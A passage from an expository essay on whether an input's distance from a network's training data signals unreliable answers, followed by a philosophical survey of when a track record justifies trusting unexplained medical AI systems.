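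The networks' internal coordinates still held information about which collection an image came from. Simple classifiers trained on these same coordinates distinguished the collections with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.81. But training these classifiers required labelled examples from both collections. A hospital can't train one to recognise a source of images that nobody has anticipated, so they can't replace a distance measure.

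Tran's result applies to an unusual case, because the test images came from the same collection that training had tried to make indistinguishable. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the same five measures had an average AUC of 0.83, though that network also differed in other ways, such as having 2,048 internal coordinates instead of 16. Tran tested only whether distance reveals an image's source, not whether it reveals a wrong diagnosis. The study still shows that a small distance may reflect how developers trained a network rather than how familiar the input is.

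### Objects on unrelated backgrounds

The most consistent evidence that errors increase with distance from the training data comes from edited photographs. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of photographs and placed them on 260 backgrounds from which they had removed the original objects. A bird might replace another bird or a television. They made about 954,000 such images and tested 35 vision models on them.

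Bersch and colleagues measured how closely an object was related to a background by comparing the object's class with the class of the object originally in that background. The final layer of an image classifier has a list of weights for each class, and classes with similar lists count as related. They averaged this measure over ten classifiers. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points from the most to the least related pairs, and it trended downwards for all 35 models.

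This is a distance between an object and its background, not between an image and the training data. It can stand in for distance from the training data if unrelated pairs are rare there, which is plausible, but the study doesn't measure this. The trend holds only on average. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise as the object became less related to the background, though the trend was weak for 51 of these. Rising trends were more common for human environments than for natural scenes.

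The choice of measure mattered even more. Bersch and colleagues derived two kinds of distance from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. When they measured distance by comparing the class weights of a classifier trained on top of DINOv2, accuracy fell by 10 points from the nearest pairs to the farthest. When they compared the network's representations of each class's images, accuracy fell and then rose with distance, and was about 2 points higher for the farthest pairs than for the nearest. Distances based on a dictionary of word meanings also gave a U-shaped curve.

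Bersch and colleagues argue that class weights are the right choice, because they capture what distinguishes one class from another, which is what matters when an object and its background suggest different answers. They may well be right, but a user without their test results would have had little basis for choosing between two distances from the same network. Drug-binding researchers had the same difficulty when pose similarity and chemical similarity conflicted.

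### Changing the training data instead of the test

In these comparisons, the distant inputs may also be harder or easier than the near ones. Jiang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, avoided this problem by keeping the test fixed and changing the training data, as the experiment with deleted cyclones did. They trained networks to estimate the ratio between the heights of two bars in a bar chart. They divided the possible ratios into 94 narrow bins and set some aside for testing. They chose 28 other bins for training in one of four ways: at random, evenly spread, as far as possible from the test bins, or only from the low end.

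Networks were more accurate when trained on random or evenly spread ratios, and less reliable when the training ratios were far from the test bins. When few different ratios were available, evenly spread ratios gave more stable results than random ones. Jiang and colleagues trained 800 networks and concluded that the networks' biases "simply depend on the training-test distance".

This is good evidence that distance can cause errors, but the task is unusually favourable. The researchers measured distance in the one quantity the network had to estimate, so every difference was relevant to the answer. They also kept line widths and colours constant. For a medical image, nobody knows which of the many differences matter, and the measured distance includes them all.

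### Accuracy on the line

Distance might also help predict how a whole network will perform on new data, even if it can't identify the individual errors. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many networks' accuracy on held-out data with their accuracy on shifted data, including photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. The two were often closely related by

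z(accuracy on new data) = a × z(accuracy on held-out data) + b

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The numbers a and b are the same for every network but differ between pairs of datasets. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a network with 90% accuracy on held-out data gets about 78% on the new data, and one with 95% gets about 87%.

Where this pattern holds, the shift lowers every network's accuracy by a predictable amount, and the network with the best held-out accuracy is also the best choice for the new data. But finding a and b requires labelled examples from the new source. The formula also predicts only overall accuracy, not which answers are wrong.

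Miller and colleagues also found that the relationship was weaker for some artificially corrupted photographs and for Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images from several hospitals. Pizzochero and Ratti took their patches from Camelyon17. Their network's AUC fell by only 0.04 at the second hospital, but a high score at the first hospital is not a dependable reason to expect such a small loss elsewhere.

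### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do after a shift:

error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + ½d + λ

Engineers can estimate the first term from held-out data. The second term, ½d, measures how different the new inputs are from the training inputs, but counts only differences that could affect classifiers of the kind in use. It is the largest gap, across all pairs of classifiers that the network's design allows, between how often the two disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. The third term, λ, is the sum of the best joint classifier's error rates on the two distributions, where the best joint classifier is the one with the lowest such sum.

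The proof is short. In use, the network can be wrong only where the best joint classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of ½d, their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in use than on the training distribution. On the training distribution, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½d gives the bound.

Suppose the network is wrong on 3% of held-out inputs, ½d is 20%, and the best joint classifier is wrong on 2% of training inputs and 4% of new ones. The error rate in use is then at most 3 + 20 + 6 = 29%, but it could be 3% or lower. Like the bound that Zhao and colleagues give for language models, this bound doesn't imply that a larger distance leads to more errors.

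For many real networks the bound is uninformative, because ½d is close to its maximum of 1. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital of a chest X-ray almost perfectly, so a classifier could answer "yes" for nearly every Mount Sinai image and "no" for nearly every NIH image. It would disagree with a classifier that always answers "no" on nearly all Mount Sinai images and almost no NIH images. This makes ½d nearly 1, and the bound then allows an error rate of 100%. Yet networks that recognised race lost little accuracy between hospitals.

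λ is a reminder that some failures don't show up in the inputs at all. Imagine two hospitals whose images look exactly alike, but whose pathologists give opposite labels to the same borderline 10% of cases. The distance between the images is zero by any measure. On each borderline case, every classifier is wrong at one of the hospitals, so λ is at least 10%. Nobody could discover this without labels from the second hospital.

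The bound also explains why it can be risky to train a network to make ½d small in representation space, as with the skin-lesion network. If the training removes differences that matter to the diagnosis, λ may grow, and the error rate may rise even though the two collections look more alike.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, such as 90% of the time. The method works with any network, even one whose answers nobody can explain.

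For example, each of 99 held-out cases gets a score, which is higher the less probability the network gave to the right answer. The 90th lowest score is the threshold. For a new case, each possible answer gets the score it would have if it were right, and the prediction includes every answer whose score doesn't exceed the threshold.

If the new case comes from the same distribution as the 99 held-out cases, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. This argument holds as long as the new case is interchangeable with the held-out ones.

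After a distribution shift, the new case is no longer interchangeable with the earlier ones. Suppose 90% of the X-rays at one hospital come from standard machines and 10% from portable ones, and the sets contain the right answer for 95% of the standard images and 45% of the portable ones. The overall rate is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90%, which matches the guarantee. At a second hospital, 60% of the images come from portable machines, and the rate falls to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 45 = 65%. The sets would look the same as before, so a user could not tell from them that the guarantee had failed.

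*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by giving more weight to held-out cases of a kind that is more common in use. Here each portable image would count 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 times and each standard one about 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 times. This works if the two mixes are known and the same image would have the same diagnosis at either hospital. It can't help with a kind of image that never appeared in the held-out data, because there are no cases to reweight. For such an image, only a set that lists every possible answer would be sure to contain the right one.

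### When to treat a large distance as a warning

A large distance from the training data is a good reason to doubt an answer when the distance comes from something the answer depends on. This was true of the bar charts and of FourCastNet's cyclones, where the storms removed from training were stronger than any that remained. Distance is a poorer reason for doubt when inputs differ in ways that hardly affect the task, as the clean radar images did. A small distance is never enough to justify trust, because the model may have learned to ignore a difference between the inputs, or the labels may follow another rule at the new site.

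Before using distance as a warning, a hospital could collect a few hundred cases with confirmed diagnoses and check whether errors rise with distance among answers of similar confidence. It could also use those cases to measure the network's accuracy, which is a better guide than distance to whether it should use the network at all. Distance could then help staff choose which answers to review and notice later changes, such as a new scanner, before anyone has collected new diagnoses.

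## Whether a track record justifies trust without an explanation

A hospital that tests a network on a few hundred of its own patients learns how often the network is right at that hospital, but not why. Philosophers disagree about whether such a track record can justify relying on the network's next answer. They mainly disagree about what a user needs besides the score. Hardly any think that a high score on one test is enough, or that people may never rely on a system they can't explain.

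### Epistemic opacity

Much of the debate uses the term "epistemically opaque", which comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its results. It is essentially opaque if the limits of the human mind make it impossible for that person to know all of this. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, illustrate this with a program stopped partway through. Nobody could say what state it was in earlier or work out what it would do next, because people calculate slowly and can't keep much in mind at once.

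A process can be opaque even if nobody is hiding anything. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) notes that engineers can read every weight in a network but generally can't interpret the weights in terms of the network's subject matter. A physics-based weather model is also opaque in Humphreys's sense, because nobody can follow all its calculations, although meteorologists know the equations behind them. So this kind of opacity can't be the whole difference between neural networks and methods that scientists already accept.

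### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Bayer launched aspirin in 1899, according to EBSCO's *History of aspirin*. *The mechanism of action of aspirin* (2003) credits John Vane with discovering in 1971 that the drug works by inhibiting an enzyme. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, but why it works is still uncertain.

Some bioethicists use such cases to defend unexplained AI. They argue that doctors were justified in prescribing aspirin before 1971 because they had evidence that it helped patients. There can be equally good evidence that a network is accurate, so doctors can be justified in using it too. They also argue that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that this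 was false. And if a hospital chooses a less accurate system because people can understand it, some patients will have a diagnosis missed that the more accurate system would have caught.

But a test on held-out data is weaker evidence than a drug trial. A randomised trial compares patients who get the drug with similar patients who don't, so it can show that the drug causes the improvement. A held-out test shows only that a network's answers are right on data from one source. The COVID-19 networks passed such tests partly by using left-right markers. Aspirin tablets are also the same at every hospital, whereas scanners, archives and the mix of patients vary.

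The bioethicists largely answer this objection in their recommendations. They would restrict each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, test it on several datasets and in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards. The comparison with aspirin is quite convincing under these conditions, but few medical networks would have met them with a held-out score alone.

### Computational reliabilism

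Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing any optics. Durán and Formanek adapted this view to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019) and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI. In their example, staff are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose calculated by a reliable system, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

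Durán and Jongsma look at four indicators to judge whether a system is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, check that a result doesn't depend on an arbitrary feature of the model, consider how well similar methods have worked in the past, and ask experts to assess the system.

Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency can't replace these indicators. Suppose a second program produces a heat map to explain a network's answer. A doctor then has to trust the second program, which may leave out important variables, and explaining that program would raise the same problem. This is a good argument against trusting untested heat maps. It is less convincing against explanations that researchers have tested by altering the network, as they did with modular addition, and it doesn't apply to a model simple enough for people to read directly.

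The argument is also a problem for computational reliabilism, because someone could ask what shows that the experts are reliable. A reliabilist can answer that the process only has to be reliable, not proven reliable. That answer may settle when a belief is justified, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to buy the system.

The paper's formal definition is also undemanding. It requires only that a reliable system's next results be more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that had been right by luck. If guessing is right 50% of the time, a system that is right 60% of the time would pass, but that is too low for choosing a chemotherapy dose. The paper is inconsistent about transparency too. The abstract states that computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but a later passage calls it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

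Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a justified belief is enough to justify acting on it. If a reliable system predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that some of the arguments are compelling but that there are still reasons for fear, beginning with this gap between belief and action. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that their commentators' most prominent shared concern was whether computational reliabilism has merit as an alternative to transparency.

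Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, develops the view further by treating reliability as a propensity, which is more than a track record. A reliable system would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet. Besides technical performance, his indicators now include how well a system incorporates scientific concepts and expert knowledge, and whether researchers accept it after debate and replication. He doesn't say how to weigh these indicators when they conflict, so two hospitals could apply his account to the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

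Durán also allows that a system may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgment. This disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, since doctors in different countries may treat the same cancer differently. But if reliability can be local, a doctor in Denmark needs to know whether Watson's American record applies there.

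### Why past accuracy may not be enough

Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but denies that past accuracy alone can justify that reliance. Deep learning's general success doesn't help, because nobody has counted the failed attempts to train a good network. A particular network's test results are better evidence, but he finds them insufficient for two reasons.

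Training can produce many networks that score equally well on a test but behave differently in use, a problem called underspecification, so the score can't show which to choose. Rare events may also be more common, or more extreme, than the test cases suggest. Suppose 1,000 test cases include measurements of a quantity that varies around zero, and a later measurement breaks the record. If the quantity follows a bell curve, the chance that the new record is more than twice the old one is roughly one in three million. If it follows a Cauchy distribution, which has much fatter tails, the chance is about one in two.

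Duede argues that opacity makes both problems worse because scientists can't inspect a network to find out when it will fail. He also thinks the usual reasons for trusting instruments don't apply to networks. People trust a mercury thermometer because it depends on a regular physical process, and a simulation because it follows a procedure based on theory. He argues that networks don't work in either of these ways, and that trusting one isn't like trusting a human expert either. He concludes that scientists' trust in deep learning must have a new kind of justification.

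However, fat tails are a problem for transparent models too. A two-line formula fitted to the same 1,000 measurements would be just as exposed to an event far outside them, although a user could at least see what it would predict. Underspecification is more of a problem for networks, but a hospital can reduce it by testing each candidate network on its own patients. Duede's argument shows that a test score can't justify trust in every situation, but it leaves open whether the score can justify trust in situations like those of the test.

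### The case for interpretable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. She pointed out that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, since otherwise it could replace the black box. She also argued that a readable model is often just as accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful variables. One of her examples uses a few rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

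Rich Caruana and colleagues tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. A neural network was the most accurate method, but it ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others. This was true in the hospitals' data because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma.

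Defenders of black boxes correctly point out that the network predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. But a held-out test would not have revealed that mistake, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. A doctor reading the model would have seen that it treated asthma as protective, and would have known that this was wrong.

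Durán and Jongsma object that building interpretable algorithms might defeat the purpose of having AI at all. This assumes that interpretable models are less useful, which Rudin disputes. Her claim is empirical, and it probably holds for some tasks and not for others. It is plausible when the data are a table of meaningful variables, such as age and previous arrests, but much less plausible when they are the pixels of a chest X-ray.

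The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability isn't worth pursuing for its own sake. She said that the word has no settled meaning and that people want interpretability mainly for other purposes, such as justifying their beliefs or preventing discrimination. They can often achieve these in other ways, such as comparing a system's error rates across groups. Her argument fits the asthma case fairly well. Someone could have found the problem by comparing the predictions with treatment records, without inspecting the model, but they would first have needed a reason to look at asthma.

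### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, argues that "link uncertainty", rather than opacity, prevents people from understanding a phenomenon through a model. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She contrasts a network that detects skin cancer with one that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The networks are equally opaque, but doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, whereas no comparable evidence connects faces with sexual orientation. The skin-cancer network can therefore contribute to understanding in a way that the other can't.

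Durán's main example is similar. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from everyone else. Its AUC was 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggests that the original success wasn't simply overfitting. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

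Durán replies that a person's face cannot justify the belief that they are a criminal, however accurate the network is. Whether a person counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no information about either. Its success may also have come from some difference between the two sets of photographs. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out differences in lighting, angle and clothing, but the COVID-19 studies show how hard such differences are to find.

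Durán compares the network to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which predicted their positions well but misrepresented how they move. This comparison supports only part of his argument. Someone who only wanted to know where Mars would be next month could still rely on Ptolemy's model. A weak link between a model and the world is a much better reason to doubt that the model explains anything than to doubt its predictions. Radiologists knew of no link between chest X-rays and race, yet the networks that predicted race from X-rays stayed accurate at new hospitals.

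Strong evidence linking the inputs to the outcome doesn't guarantee reliability either. Doctors knew that COVID-19 makes the lungs look cloudy, so there was good evidence that X-rays contain signs of the disease, but the networks still relied heavily on other cues. To know that a particular network relies on the right link, researchers need to know which features it uses, or at least test whether it still works when the irrelevant ones change. Sullivan may be right that people don't need to know every detail of a network, but knowing that its inputs contain relevant information isn't enough.

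### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2019) accepts that unexplained answers can be worth using and asks what problems they may cause later. The title is his term for relying on answers without finding out why they are right. Aspirin is one of his examples. He dates the explanation of how it works to 1995 instead of 1971, perhaps because he thinks an explanation needs more detail than the name of the enzyme.

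Zittrain's simplest worry is that unexplained systems may fail in unusual situations. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and Google's image classifier identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Zittrain thinks a system with a theory of whiskers and ears would be harder to fool. Measured pixel by pixel, the altered photograph was extremely close to one the classifier got right, so even a small change to an input can cause this kind of failure.

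He is more concerned about what happens when many such systems interact. His example doesn't involve machine learning. In 2011, two Amazon sellers were offering the same used book about flies. One automatically set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other at 127.059% of the first's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the prices by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.27

At one round a day, a book that started at $100 would cost more than $1.7 million after 41 days. The cheaper copy had reached about that price when the biologist Michael Eisen heard of it.

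Both rules made sense separately, and testing either one against ordinary competitors would have revealed no problem. Both were also completely explained, so explaining each part of a system doesn't ensure that the parts work well together. The explanation did make the problem quick to diagnose, because Eisen could work out both rules from a few days of prices. That would have been much harder with two neural networks.

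Zittrain points out that testing every combination of drugs with unknown mechanisms in advance soon becomes impossible as their number grows. Their harmful interactions are often discovered only after people start taking them. Twenty drugs can form 190 pairs but more than a million combinations of any size. A theory of how the drugs work could show which combinations to test first. Without one, doctors have a track record for each drug but almost none for most combinations.

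Zittrain's last worry is that companies may be satisfied with answers and that researchers will stop looking for theories. He doesn't want to ban unexplained systems, and he would happily accept a pizza recipe without a theory. When more is at stake, he wants society to record where it relies on unexplained answers and to place widely used data and algorithms where academics can study them. The proposal is sensible, but it would mostly help people find these cases, and the systems would still be as difficult to explain.

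### Judging whether a new case is like the earlier ones

Any argument from a track record depends on two claims: that the system has usually been right on cases of a certain kind, and that the new case is of that kind. Counting correct answers can establish the first claim but not the second. Arguments for trusting unexplained systems include the second claim as a condition. The bioethicists restrict a system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, and Durán requires "an appropriate range of cases".

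Every new case belongs to many groups at once, and a system's accuracy can differ between them. Suppose a network has been right on 950 of 1,000 chest X-rays, including 70 of the 100 taken on portable machines. Eight of those 100 patients were over 80, and the network was right about all eight. For a new patient of 85 with a portable X-ray, the relevant accuracy could be 95% (all patients), 70% (portable X-rays) or 100% (portable X-rays of patients over 80). The last group is most like the new patient, but eight correct answers are weak evidence, because a network with a true error rate of 31% would still have a 5% chance of getting all eight right. A narrower group matches the new case better but contains fewer results, and we can't tell from the results alone which differences between patients matter.

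If new cases come from the same source as the tested ones, and nothing at that source has changed, regular checks on random samples can largely show whether a system is reliable enough to trust. A hospital that only wants to know the system's average accuracy across its own mix of patients doesn't need an explanation. It needs more than these checks when it installs a new scanner or uses the answers for a new decision.

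Measuring the distance from the training data can show that something has changed but not whether the change matters, as with the clean radar images. It can also miss a change. In the asthma case, the danger came from a change in treatment. The patients could have matched earlier ones in every variable that the network used, in which case their distance from the training data would have been zero. In their 2026 study of lymph-node images, Pizzochero and Ratti suggest another use for distance. If the cases a network got right are all close to its training data, they give little support to its answers on cases farther away.

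Knowing about the phenomenon helps people decide which differences between cases should matter. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that a chest tube is a treatment for a collapsed lung, not a sign of an untreated one. Meteorologists can recognise that a cyclone will be stronger than any in the record. But someone with this knowledge could still misjudge which differences affect the network's output. A radiologist would consider two X-rays alike if they differed only in the style of the left-right marker, but the COVID-19 networks treated them very differently.

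An explanation of the computation can show which differences affect the network's output, but it can't show on its own whether they should. Someone who learned that a network lowers its risk estimate for patients with asthma would also need some medical knowledge to see the problem. The two kinds of explanation are most useful together, and neither has to be complete. For example, researchers can discover that a marker affects the output just by swapping it and seeing whether the output changes.

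Tests on labelled cases from the new source can often replace both explanations, as they did for the COVID-19 networks. Such tests aren't possible for a storm stronger than any on record, or for a drug that chemists haven't made yet. A formal checker can verify a mathematical proof, so people don't have to judge whether to trust the system that produced it. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, likewise exempts systems whose answers people can check independently, because the check, rather than the system, then has to be reliable.

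For other systems, Scorzato takes one of the stronger positions against relying on a track record. He argues that every estimate of error depends on assumptions, because infinitely many models fit any set of data but make different predictions about the next case. Statistics can deal with errors whose distribution is known, but not with a biased selection of data or a wrong model. Assessing those problems requires further assumptions, and he argues that the complexity of deep networks makes their reliability hard to estimate. In the first version of his abstract, he called interpretability a precondition for assessing the reliability of any model. In a later version, he called it a precondition only for "a plausible assessment".

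Even the later claim seems too strong for a hospital that keeps testing random samples of its own cases. Its estimate assumes that next month's patients will be much like this month's, but people can check that without interpreting the network. Scorzato's claim is more plausible where no such samples exist. But even there, understanding a model doesn't remove the need for assumptions, as his own example shows. Physicists understood Newton's laws very well and tested them for more than two centuries before discovering that they don't always hold.
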